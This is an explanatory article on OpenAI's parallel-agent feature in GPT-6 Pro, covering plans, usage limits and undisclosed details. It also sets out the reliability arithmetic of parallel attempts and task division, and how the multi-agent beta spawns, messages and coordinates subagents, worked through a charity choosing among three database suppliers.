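# Parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro: how ChatGPT divides a task among several agents

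## What OpenAI added to GPT-6 Pro, and who can use it

GPT-6 Pro is the option for difficult questions in the Chat tab of ChatGPT, the AI assistant from the American company OpenAI. On 16 October 2026 OpenAI updated it so that several AI agents can work on different parts of a single request at the same time. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search and taking in their results before it continues.

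OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list three changes to GPT-6 Pro. The model now responds faster, makes better use of plugins and tools to carry out tasks, and can put multiple agents to work on "different parts of a task in parallel". Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open completed tasks to see what each agent did.

OpenAI released the three changes together but did not connect them in the entry. It did not attribute the faster responses to several agents sharing the work. The extra speed could just as well come from better hardware, or from a model that produces less text before it answers. OpenAI also did not claim that the answers are more accurate than before. The line on plugins and tools comes closest to a claim about quality.

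OpenAI's products already had parallel agents before October. The GPT-5.6 models, launched in the summer of 2026, came with an "ultra mode". Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Work Powered by Latest Model GPT-5.6* described it as the highest-performance setting, which coordinates multiple agents in parallel. The October update brought parallel agents to GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab, where people hold ordinary conversations.

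### Agents, subagents and what they work with

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, often only part of a word, and AI companies usually charge developers by the number of tokens that go in and come out. The model's context is everything it has before it when it produces the next token, including the user's request, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the results of any searches so far. A context has a maximum size, and a long task can fill it.

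A tool is anything outside the model that the model can use, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Plugins connect ChatGPT to other services. In late October, for example, OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, which let ChatGPT find emails and update calendar events. Plugins can therefore change things in a user's accounts as well as look them up, which matters more when several agents work at once.

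A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a task. It has its own context. The lead agent (the "root agent" in OpenAI's developer documentation) receives the user's request, hands out the parts and writes the final answer.

Suppose a user asks for a comparison of the parental-leave rules in four countries. A single agent would research the countries one after another, and its context would fill up with material on all four. With subagents, the lead agent could assign each country to a different subagent, wait for their findings and then write the comparison. This illustrates the general method. OpenAI has not published how GPT-6 Pro does it in Chat or confirmed that there is a lead agent, although something in the system has to split up the request and combine the results.

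### Chat, Work, Codex and the several meanings of "Pro"

ChatGPT has three parts: Chat for conversation, Codex for programming, and Work for longer office tasks. Work can use connected apps and files to do research and to produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), published when a new desktop app brought the three parts together. Each part has its own choice of models. Work and Codex share a usage allowance, while Chat has separate limits, so a change to Chat, such as the October update, doesn't necessarily affect the other two.

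GPT-6 Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model in its largest run up to then, using more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days".

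In the Chat menu, users choose "GPT-6" and then set a level of thinking: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every level up to Extra High. Only Pro uses GPT-6 Astra, whose name does not appear in the menu. Moving the slider from Extra High to Pro therefore changes the model as well as how long it thinks.

"Pro" is also the name of ChatGPT's higher-priced personal subscription, which includes GPT-6 Pro. Business and Enterprise customers get GPT-6 Pro too, without needing the Pro plan. An older model option, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, remains in the menu and on some plans draws on the same allowance as GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI warns business customers in its help page *ChatGPT Business models and limits* that Pro is a model option, not another name for their Premium seats.

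On 7 October OpenAI gave GPT-6 in Chat the ability to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, but only at the levels below Pro. Nine days later, it gave GPT-6 Pro users a view of the agents' progress, which they can follow while they wait for the answer.

### Two announcements and a news report

In a post on X, OpenAI presented parallel agents as available to Pro users in the Chat tab. But in the release notes, it wrote that the update "is rolling out to eligible Pro users" and that availability in managed workspaces depends on workspace settings and eligibility for the rollout. A managed workspace is an account that an organisation runs for its members, as in the Business and Enterprise plans.

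According to the release notes, some subscribers would get the feature before others, and some might not be "eligible", a term OpenAI did not define. The post gave the impression that subscribers would have it on 16 October. The release notes are probably the better guide, because access to Astra itself seems to have varied among subscribers in September. In *Clarification Needed*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, two Pro subscribers reported only partial access to Astra, although they were paying for a plan that was supposed to include it. One had it in Chat in the desktop app but not on the web or on a phone, and the other had it only in the Codex app.

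The phrase "Pro users" is unclear. It most naturally means people on the Pro plan, but the rollout apparently also includes Business and Enterprise customers whose administrators allow it, because the sentence about managed workspaces would otherwise have no purpose. OpenAI gave no date for when those customers would get the update.

The next day, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) described a different feature, in which users can send one request to multiple agents that all work on it at the same time. In the parental leave example, four agents would each compare all four countries, and someone would then have to choose among the four answers or combine them. OpenAI's wording suggests that each agent would cover one country. The EconoTimes report is only a few sentences long and cites no test of the product, so there is little reason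 to prefer it to OpenAI's own description.

### Plans, prices and message limits

In late 2026 OpenAI sold the Pro plan in three versions: Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named for its monthly price in dollars. All three include GPT-6 Pro. One OpenAI help page lists only Pro 100 and Pro 200 as eligible, but another, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, mentions the weekly GPT-6 Pro message limit on Pro 500, so the omission looks like an oversight.

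| Plan | GPT-6 Pro in Chat | Limit on GPT-6 Pro messages |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | None applies |
| Plus | No (GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex only) | None applies |
| Pro 100 | Yes | Weekly, no figure in the help pages; shared with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
| Pro 200 | Yes | Weekly, no figure in the help pages |
| Pro 500 | Yes | Weekly, no figure in the help pages |
| Business Standard | Yes | 15 a month, shared with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
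| Business Premium | Yes | 50 a week, shared with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
| Enterprise | Yes, if the workspace permits it | Depends on the workspace |

OpenAI confirms that personal subscribers have a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro but doesn't give the number. When Pro 200 subscribers reach it, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is considerably weaker. They can also select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro manually until they use up a separate daily allowance. Pro 100 subscribers can't fall back on GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, because it shares a weekly allowance with GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI announced parallel agents only for GPT-6 Pro, so subscribers who reach the limit presumably lose them until the allowance resets.

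Subscribers can buy credits to continue past their allowance in Work, Codex and ChatGPT's add-ons for Microsoft Office. OpenAI's list of places where personal credits work does not include Chat, so buying credits may not help there.

OpenAI changed the limits twice in the autumn. On 29 September, at its developer conference, it introduced Pro 500 and reopened Pro 200 to new subscribers, with a smaller allowance than before at the same price. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that the Pro 200 allowance would fall by half from 30 October. In an earlier version of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI said that anyone with an active Pro 200 subscription between 22 September and the morning of 29 September could keep the old allowance through 29 October. So when parallel agents arrived in mid-October, two people paying $200 a month could have different limits on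 how often they used them.

Subscribers objected, and on 29 October OpenAI cancelled the reduction. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported that usage limits had doubled on all three Pro plans, which is how Thibault Sottiaux, a product executive at OpenAI, had announced the change on X. The help page specifies that the doubling applies to Work and Codex, and on Pro 200 only to subscribers who had the lower allowance. For GPT-6 Pro messages in Chat, the limits on Pro 100 and Pro 500 stayed the same, and the lower weekly limit on Pro 200 rose to match the higher one.

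The message limits are clearest for business customers. A Standard seat includes 15 Pro messages a month, while a Premium seat includes 50 a week, or about 217 a month. Fifteen messages a month is about one every other day, which is enough for an occasional hard problem but leaves little room to experiment with how to phrase a request that several agents will share.

GPT-6 Astra was off by default in Enterprise workspaces at launch, according to OpenAI's September help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. A workspace owner has to enable it, either for everyone or for specific roles, and an earlier setting that gave members early access to new models does not carry over. For Enterprise customers who pay by the token, OpenAI's rate card lists a separate price for GPT-6 Pro. If OpenAI bills these customers for every subagent's tokens, they would be the first to notice what parallel agents cost.

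In November OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but did not add it to Chat. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new models as available in Work, Codex and the developer API. According to OpenAI's help page on models, which it revised after the release, regular Chat keeps its existing choices. The Pro option still runs on GPT-6 Astra, so test results for GPT-6.2 Astra do not describe the model that people use when they select GPT-6 Pro.

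The limits themselves could also change. In late November, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, OpenAI was testing a single allowance for Chat and Work with some Pro subscribers, and reportedly planned to extend it to the Plus, Pro and Business plans in December. OpenAI's help pages still describe the allowances as separate. If OpenAI merges them, a long task in Work could use up capacity that a subscriber wanted for Chat, and the weekly count of GPT-6 Pro messages might disappear.

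### Why Plus subscribers have Astra but not GPT-6 Pro

Plus is the personal plan below Pro. Its subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex but not in Chat, so they do not get GPT-6 Pro's parallel agents, though many had expected to.

In its launch announcement of 3 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra would become available over the coming days to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Notebookcheck reported that Sottiaux wrote the next day that the rollout had reached Plus. But Plus subscribers found that GPT-5.6 Sol was still the best model available in Chat. According to OpenAI's help pages, this was a limit of the plan rather than a delay. Plus covered Astra in Work and Codex, but using it in Chat required a more expensive plan.

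The subscriber who started the forum thread already had Astra in the Work tab, but argued that a normal reader would take "available to all ChatGPT Plus users" to include Chat, where long-standing users have their conversations, projects and habits. If OpenAI had always meant only Work and Codex, the subscriber argued, it should have said so at launch.

Read literally, OpenAI's promise was kept. The announcement, as 9to5Mac quoted it, also promised "GPT‑6 Astra Pro" to users on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and did not list Plus. OpenAI now documents that Astra appears in Chat only at the Pro level of thinking, which Plus does not include, so Plus users don't get it there. But the subscriber was right that a reader could not have worked out this restriction from the announcement alone, because the promise of Astra to Plus users was not tied to particular tabs.

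Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread. One participant asked customer support, and an automated system confirmed the current division and then passed the case to a specialist. Others predicted that Plus would eventually get Astra in Chat because earlier models had reached the more expensive plans first, though another participant pointed out that this was a guess.

GPT-6 arrived in Chat for Plus subscribers on 7 October, which may have added to the confusion. That model is GPT-6 Sol, and Plus includes only its Medium and High levels of extended thinking. To use Astra, Plus subscribers still have to go to Work or Codex, where their limits are tighter than those on the Pro plans. OpenAI estimates in *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours for tasks that run on the subscriber's own computer. The three Pro plans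 have no five-hour limit in Work or Codex, but they still have an overall allowance.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI said the update brings "faster responses" but published no figures. It did not describe the tasks or say whether the comparison is with GPT-6 Pro as it was the week before. It also released no test of answer quality with and without parallel agents. Users can't tell from the announcement how much time the feature saves, or whether it makes any difference to a question that can't be split cleanly into parts.

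OpenAI said "multiple" agents but did not give the number, which might be fixed or might vary with the task or the price of the plan. It also did not say whether every agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. A system of this kind can use a strong model to plan and cheaper ones to carry out the parts of the task, and the statement that Astra powers GPT-6 Pro does not quite rule this out.

OpenAI also has not said whether the model decides when to divide a task or the user has to ask. The release notes do not mention a switch for turning the agents on or off. OpenAI has documented these matters in some detail for its multi-agent beta, a test feature for developers, but it has not said that GPT-6 Pro in Chat works the same way.

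In Work and Codex, OpenAI measures usage by the amount of work, so a long task uses more of the allowance than a short one. GPT-6 Pro in Chat has a message limit instead, and OpenAI has not confirmed whether a request that starts several agents counts as one message. Given the ordinary meaning of "message", it probably does. In that case, subscribers get the additional computing at no extra charge and have good reason to send large requests. If each agent counts separately, a request that starts five agents would use a third of a Business Standard user's 15 monthly messages.

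OpenAI also did not explain how users control what the agents do with tools. *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, its announcement of the Work tab, says that users can answer questions during a task, change its direction and approve important actions. For GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI mentioned only that users can follow progress and open completed tasks. It did not say whether a user can stop one agent and let the others continue, whether all the agents can use all the connected plugins, or whether an agent has to ask before it sends an email or changes a calendar.

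## Many attempts at one question and many agents on one task

The usual way to give a model more computation is to let it think for longer. One agent works through a chain of steps, each depending on the last, and the user waits for all of them. Running work in parallel adds computation without lengthening the chain, either by making many attempts at one question or by dividing one task among many agents.

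With parallel attempts, the system asks the model the same question several times and settles on one answer. With a divided task, it gives each agent a different part. In the parental leave example, four agents make parallel attempts if each covers all four countries, and they divide the task if each covers one. "Multiple agents in parallel" could describe either method. Parallel attempts protect against a single try going wrong, while division is for tasks too large or varied for one agent to handle well.

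### Choosing one answer from several attempts

Repeated attempts differ because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Different early choices can lead one attempt to a correct solution and another to an approach that fails.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. If it makes four independent attempts, the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so at least one is right about 87% of the time. But the user wants one answer, so the system has to select a correct one. If it picks at random, the chance of a correct answer is still 40%.

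Voting, the simplest method, takes the most common answer. It works for questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. It helps less when the wrong attempts tend to give the same answer.

| How the system chooses among four attempts | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Picks one at random | 40% |
| Takes a vote, when all wrong attempts give the same answer | 35% |
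| Takes a vote, when all wrong attempts give different answers | 61% |
| Always recognises a correct attempt | 87% |

(The voting figures assume the system breaks ties at random.) When the model tends to make the same mistake, voting does worse than asking once, because that mistake wins the vote more often than the correct answer does.

Scoring can get closer to 87%. For a programming task, the system can run each attempt against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Essays and legal analyses have no such test, so another model usually has to judge the attempts. In this example, to do better than a single attempt, the judge has to pick a correct attempt in more than 46% of the cases where there is one.

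The system can also merge the attempts by having a model read them all and write a new answer. This suits long answers like the parental leave comparison, since no two attempts would match word for word. A merged answer can combine the best material from each attempt, but it can include an error from any of them.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice they usually aren't. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results from SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts, each with a 55.9% chance of success, would have solved about 96%.

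According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the benchmark has 262 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed about 82 of them four times in a row. If its failures had been independent, that number would have been about 10. Some tasks are much harder than others, and a model that lacks the knowledge for a task will probably still lack it on the next attempt.

GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. One attempt by the newer model therefore solved more tasks than four by the older one. The four-attempt figures are a best case, because OpenAI counted the best of the four attempts and the benchmark's grader identified it, whereas ChatGPT has no answer key for choosing the best answer to a user's question.

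### OpenAI's Pro options from o1 to GPT-6

OpenAI has offered a Pro option in ChatGPT since December 2024, but has rarely explained how it works. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* described the first version, o1 pro mode, as a form of the o1 model that "uses more compute to think harder". That could mean one longer chain of thought, several attempts at the same question, or both.

OpenAI's documentation page *o1-pro* lists the developer version at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of ordinary o1. A system that discards most of its attempts would be expensive to run, but the price alone doesn't establish that o1-pro works this way. OpenAI also limited the model to one of its developer interfaces, partly to support "multi-turn model interactions before responding". This suggests that the model does several rounds of work before it answers, though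 the rounds may not run in parallel.

OpenAI gave the clearest description in August 2025, in the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's safety and capabilities. It described GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 Thinking in a setting that used "parallel test time compute". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. GPT-5 Pro was therefore the same model with more computation for each question, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for not repeating the safety tests in the Pro setting.

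The phrase usually refers to several attempts at the same problem, and most likely does here. But OpenAI didn't say how many attempts there were or how the system arrived at one answer.

Competitors were more open about the general idea. When Google released Deep Think for its Gemini models in 2025, it said the mode generates many ideas at once and then revises or combines them. The same year, xAI described Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on the same problem and compare their results. Those agents all had the same question, so a system described as having several "agents" doesn't necessarily divide the task among them.

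With GPT-5.6, OpenAI separated longer thinking from parallel work. A setting called "max" gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. Ultra mode runs four agents by default and uses more tokens to get stronger results sooner. OpenAI gave no similar explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the Pro option in Chat, which it describes on its help page about models only as the strongest GPT-5.6 option for "difficult tasks and longer-running workflows".

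At first, OpenAI explained just as little about GPT-6 Pro. In September it didn't say how "GPT‑6 Astra Pro" would differ from ordinary Astra, and the benchmark tables in the announcement have no column for it. The system card doesn't describe a Pro setting either, and it has no equivalent of the GPT-5 statement about parallel compute.

The system card describes Astra working with many agents, but not in GPT-6 Pro. For a set of security tests, OpenAI ran the model in Codex at "Ultra" effort with up to 64 subagents. It also used a "test-time compute harness", which it did not describe, to produce reference solutions for a machine learning benchmark. Neither example is evidence of what happens when someone selects Pro in Chat.

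OpenAI tells business customers that "additional reasoning controls may be available" with the Pro option, but it doesn't name them and hasn't documented any that set the number of attempts or agents.

GPT-6 Pro, unlike the lower levels, can't start answering before it finishes thinking. This may be another clue that it uses parallel attempts, because a system that chooses among finished attempts would have to wait for them. But the limitation may be unrelated, since the lower levels run on a different model and OpenAI introduced early answers together with a new interface that Pro doesn't support.

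### When every part has to be right

When a task is divided among agents, the final answer can be less reliable than the individual parts. Suppose four agents each do one part, each part is right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all four parts are. If the errors are independent, the final answer is right 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81%. With ten parts, it would be about 60%. For the four-part answer to be right 95% of the time, each part would have to be right almost 99% of the time.

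SRE-Bench also works this way, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets six separate objectives. If success on each objective were independent and equally likely, Astra's 88.0% would mean it met each one about 98% of the time.

A single agent doing the same four parts in a row, with the same 95% reliability, would also end up at 81%, so the loss doesn't come from using several agents. Dividing the task improves the result only if each agent does its part better than a single agent would. That is plausible when the parts are large, because an agent that researches one country has only that country's rules in its context and is less likely to mix them up with another's.

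Dividing the work also adds two steps that can go wrong, splitting the task and combining the findings. If each of those steps is also 95% reliable, six things have to go right instead of four, and the chance that they all do falls to 74%.

The 81% applies only to tasks where one bad part ruins the result, such as a budget in which every figure feeds into the total. If one country in a four-country comparison is wrong, the other three are still correct, and a reader might catch the mistake. If the user wants a single document that could be in any of four archives, only the agent searching the right archive has to succeed.

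Correlated errors reduce the benefit of parallel attempts but make a fully correct answer to a divided task more likely. If all four attempts always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is right falls from 87% to 40%, the same as for a single attempt. If the four parts of a divided task always succeed or fail together, the chance that the whole is right rises from 81% to 95%.

The second figure is less reassuring than it looks. If all four agents rely on the same outdated database, fewer answers are wrong overall, but each wrong answer is wrong for every country. A user who checked one country would be more likely to notice the problem, since any country would reveal it, but no part of the answer would be usable.

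### Using a second agent to check a part

A system can combine the two methods by dividing a task and then using extra computation on each part, either to repeat that part or to have another agent check it.

Take the four parts that are each 95% reliable, and add a checker to each one. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the errors, the system redoes any part that fails the check, and the second try is also right 95% of the time. Each part is now right 98.8% of the time, and all four are right about 95% of the time, up from 81%. (This leaves out false alarms, where the checker rejects a correct part and the second try makes it worse.)

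Most of the gain depends on how many errors the checker catches. If it catches only 20%, the whole task is right about 85% of the time. The catch rate could easily be that low when the checker is the same model reading the same sources, because it is likely to accept the same wrong statement.

Another option is to have three agents attempt each part independently and take a majority vote. Each part would then be right at least 99.3% of the time, and the whole task about 97% of the time. But this takes twelve agents instead of four, and these figures again depend on the attempts not sharing mistakes. A checker may be better when checking is much easier than doing the work. For example, confirming that a law grants 16 weeks of leave is quicker than finding the law.

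A checker is most useful when it tests a result instead of just reading it. OpenAI used this kind of checker when grading Astra on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models look for security flaws in the software that runs code on web pages. The public grading program couldn't reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI had a second agent review the first agent's work and check whether repairing the relevant source files stopped the attack.

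### What the October wording adds

OpenAI first described how GPT-6 Pro works in the October release notes, saying that it divides a task among several agents. The "parallel test time compute" of GPT-5 Pro most likely meant repeated attempts at the same question.

It's unclear whether GPT-6 Pro uses, or ever used, the older method of parallel attempts. It may have used them at launch and dropped them in October, which would fit with the faster responses OpenAI announced, because a system with fewer attempts has less to wait for and compare. Or it may use both methods, with each agent making several hidden attempts at its own part. OpenAI's statement about parallel attempts concerned a model released a year earlier, so GPT-6 Pro may also never have used them. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out any of these possibilities.

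The difference matters most for questions that can't be split. A difficult proof may have no parts that agents could work on independently, so dividing it would do little good. Repeated attempts could help, especially if the system can check the result.

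## How a lead agent divides work among subagents

OpenAI has not published how GPT-6 Pro in Chat splits up a request. The closest system it documents is its multi-agent beta. When developers turn the beta on, a model can start subagents and coordinate them within a single API request.

The beta doesn't officially cover GPT-6 Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Pro. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide listed only the GPT-5.6 models. By November, OpenAI had added GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6 Astra.

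GPT-6 Astra can lead subagents, as it did in OpenAI's security tests, and OpenAI uses it in the examples for another developer product, the Agents API. The beta is related to the Chat feature but separate from it, so Chat could work differently at any step.

### Deciding whether and how to split the task

Suppose a charity needs a new donor database and has proposals from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The charity's manager has been discussing the project with an AI assistant that uses the beta. She uploads the proposals and the charity's data policy, and asks which supplier to choose.

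The request goes to the root, or lead, agent, which can delegate only if the developer has enabled the feature for that request. If it is enabled, OpenAI adds instructions that the developer can't edit or remove. They state that the root is the primary agent in a team, that it can start subagents, and that all the agents are "equally intelligent and capable". They also give the number of agents that can be active at once, but no rule about when to delegate.

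The model decides when to start subagents and how many to use. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that GPT-5.6's training included multi-agent coordination and that the model has a strong sense of both. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model gets these decisions right.

Developers can influence whether the model uses subagents by adding their own message. One of OpenAI's sample messages forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. Another encourages the model to use them whenever parallel work would "materially improve speed or quality".

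Delegating makes sense in the charity's case because the proposals are long and an agent can read each one without knowing what is in the others. The root could assign each subagent either one supplier or one question. If it divided the work by question, one subagent would compare all three suppliers on cost, another on timing and another on data protection.

In one of OpenAI's examples, each subagent looks up a different proposal. In another, three agents review the same change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests.

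Dividing by question makes the judgments more consistent, since a single agent applies the data policy to every supplier, but each agent has to read all three proposals. Dividing by supplier gives each agent less to read, but the root has to make sure that all three agents applied the same standard. Suppose the root divides the work by supplier.

OpenAI also recommends the beta for exploring "separate approaches to a problem concurrently", which is close to making parallel attempts. A system built this way could divide a task among subagents or have them attempt the same task in parallel, depending on the request.

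### What goes into an assignment

The root starts each subagent with a name and a first assignment. In its documentation for the Agents API, OpenAI advises developers to give each task "a clear question and expected result". For Birch, a good assignment might be:

> Read Birch's proposal and the charity's data policy. Report the total cost over three years including tax, the number of weeks until the database is running, where Birch would store the records, and whether the policy allows this. Give page numbers. If the proposal leaves out any of this, say so and do not estimate it.

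The subagents for Alder and Cedar get the same assignment with a different name in it.

The words "including tax" matter because Cedar quotes £50,000 before 20% tax, while Alder quotes £54,000 with tax included. If both subagents reported the price on the first page, Cedar would look £4,000 cheaper. With tax, Cedar costs £60,000, which is £6,000 more than Alder.

The instruction not to estimate is useful because the root agent can't easily distinguish a guess from a finding in a report. OpenAI's sample instructions for the Agents API contain a similar instruction not to invent missing details.

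### How much of the conversation a subagent inherits

When the root starts a subagent, it can use a setting called `fork_turns` to pass on some of its own context. A turn is one round of work by an agent, from receiving a message to finishing its response.

OpenAI's guide to the beta doesn't list the setting's possible values, although a sample uses "all". Codex has a setting with the same name, and an article on the Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces its description. The value can be "none", "all" or a number, such as 3 for the three most recent turns, and the default is "all". The beta probably accepts the same values.

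The choice affects what each subagent knows about the charity. The manager had said that the database has to be running before a fundraising campaign in April, and that she liked Birch's sales team. With "all", every subagent would know about the deadline, but also about the remark on Birch, which might make its assessment less neutral. With "none", a subagent would know neither, and the root would have to put any important background into the assignment. Passing on only the last three turns could leave out the deadline, because the manager mentioned it early in the conversation.

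*Codex Source Dive (III)*, a blog post about Codex's source code, describes the same trade-off in programming. According to the post, a subagent that runs speed tests may waste context if it inherits pages of notes on another part of the project, while one that checks whether two systems are compatible may miss the point without knowing the project's constraints.

Inheriting everything can also confuse a subagent about its own role. Trellis, a tool that adds its own instructions to Codex, documented a case in which a subagent inherited the record of its parent starting subagents and a rule to wait for them. It applied the rule to itself and began waiting for itself, with an eight-minute time limit. Trellis then told the main agent to always use "none".

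Whatever a subagent inherits is a copy. After that, its searches and notes go into its own context and not the root's.

In the beta, subagents use the same model and tools as the root. If the root can search the web or send an email, so can the subagent assigned only to read Birch's proposal. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe a setting to restrict the tools of one subagent.

### Keeping long contexts manageable

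To keep a long task from filling an agent's context, the system uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. In the beta, compaction runs automatically and separately for the root agent and each subagent. Developers can change how full a context gets before compaction begins.

If Cedar's proposal is 300 pages long and Alder's is 20, compaction might affect only the subagent that reads Cedar's. A single agent reading all three proposals would have to shorten its notes on Alder to make room for Cedar.

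Compaction can lose details, such as the page a price came from. The root's context grows more slowly than if it read everything itself, because it receives reports instead of whole proposals. But on a very long task, the root may also need compaction and could then lose track of which subagents it started. If this happens in Codex, CSDN recommends asking the system for a current list of agents.

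### The six actions

The beta gives agents six actions for working with each other. OpenAI's servers carry them out, so developers don't have to write code to start agents or deliver messages.

| Action | What it does | How the root might use it for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Starts a subagent and gives it a first assignment | Starts one subagent for each supplier |
| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an agent without starting a new turn | Asks a subagent that is still working to report when the offer expires |
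| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn | Asks Birch's subagent to find a missing price |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for a message or another update | Waits for the reports |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context | Stops Cedar's subagent when it starts reading years of customer reviews |
| `list_agents` | Shows all the agents, their status and their latest assignment | Checks which subagents are still working |

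The choice between `send_message` and `followup_task` depends on whether the subagent is still working. Suppose Alder's subagent finishes first and reports that the offer expires on 30 June, so the root needs the expiry dates of the other two offers. If Cedar's subagent is still reading, a message is enough. If Birch's subagent has already finished, a message won't restart it, so the root has to send a follow-up task. According to CSDN, a follow-up task for a busy agent in Codex waits until the agent finishes its current turn.

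In Codex, `wait_agent` only shows which agents have sent an update, or that none did before the time limit. It doesn't return a report. The limit is 30 seconds by default and can be up to an hour. An update may be a progress note, so the root may have to wait several times. OpenAI says that in the Agents API, too, the end of a wait doesn't mean that a subagent has finished its task.

The root can also work while the subagents do. In one of OpenAI's samples, it starts two subagents to look up two proposals, then looks up one of the proposals itself and uses the result to check the final comparison.

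The root and a subagent can both get stuck if the root waits while the subagent needs a result from a tool that runs in the developer's own program instead of on OpenAI's servers. With an ordinary web request, the program can supply that result only after OpenAI's response ends, and the response can't end while the root is waiting. OpenAI's sample avoids this by telling the root to finish its turn without waiting. Developers can also use a connection that stays open, which lets their program return each result as soon as it is ready.

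### Combining the reports

When a subagent finishes, the system immediately delivers its final answer to the agent that started it. The lead agent receives the findings but not everything the subagent read to reach them.

In its guide to subagents in Work and Codex, OpenAI says one advantage of subagents is that they keep most long search results and logs out of the main conversation. Such material can bury useful information, a problem OpenAI calls context pollution. A model can also become less reliable as less relevant details accumulate, which OpenAI calls context rot.

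The disadvantage is that the root has no record of what a subagent left out. If Cedar's proposal includes a £5,000 cancellation fee and the subagent's instructions didn't cover fees, the root may never receive that information.

Suppose the three subagents report the following:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year cost including tax | £54,000 | £48,000, but no price for moving the old records | £60,000 |
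| Time until the database is running | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Where it stores the records | United Kingdom | Ireland | Ireland |
| Does the data policy allow this? | Yes | No | Yes |

Birch looks cheapest, but its price leaves out the cost of moving the old records, so the root sends Birch's subagent a follow-up task to find that cost. The subagent already has the proposal in its context, so it doesn't have to start again. It finds a price list on Birch's website that gives £7,500 before tax, or £9,000 with tax. This brings Birch's total to £57,000, so Birch goes from £6,000 cheaper than Alder to £3,000 more expensive.

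The reports also contradict each other. Birch and Cedar would both store the records in Ireland, but Birch's subagent reported that the policy forbids this, and Cedar's reported that the policy allows it. Checking the policy is quicker than asking more agents and taking a vote, and the root can go straight to the relevant pages because the assignments asked for page numbers. Page 3 requires the charity to keep its records in the United Kingdom, but a newer appendix on page 11, which Birch's subagent missed, also permits storage in the European Union. Birch therefore meets the policy.

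OpenAI's sample request for a code review includes an instruction to "reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings", but the guide doesn't explain how the root agent should do that. The beta delivers the reports but has no separate step that compares them, so the model itself has to find and resolve any contradictions.

The root can now write the answer. Alder is the cheapest, at £54,000. Cedar would have the database running four weeks sooner but costs £6,000 more. Which is better depends on how soon April is, and the root still has the manager's remark about the campaign in its context, even if it didn't pass it on to the subagents.

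The root must also wait for all the reports it needs. In Codex, according to CSDN, a message that arrives after the root has shown its answer stays in a queue until the next turn. If the root answered before Cedar's subagent reported, it would leave out the fastest option. OpenAI says Codex waits for all the results the user requested before giving a combined response.

### How many subagents can run

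Each agent's name shows who started it. The root agent is `/root`, and Cedar's subagent might be `/root/cedar`. If that subagent starts a helper to read the data policy, the helper could be `/root/cedar/policy`. OpenAI calls this structure a tree.

By default, the beta allows three subagents to be active at once. This limit includes subagents that other subagents have started but not the root agent, so up to four agents can work at the same time. OpenAI recommends three subagents for most uses, but developers can raise the limit, and the API sets no fixed maximum.

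The three subagents that read the proposals already use the full default allowance. Cedar's subagent would have to wait for one of the others to finish before its helper could start. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain what happens if an agent tries to exceed the limit in the beta. According to *Codex Source Dive (III)*, the attempt fails in Codex.

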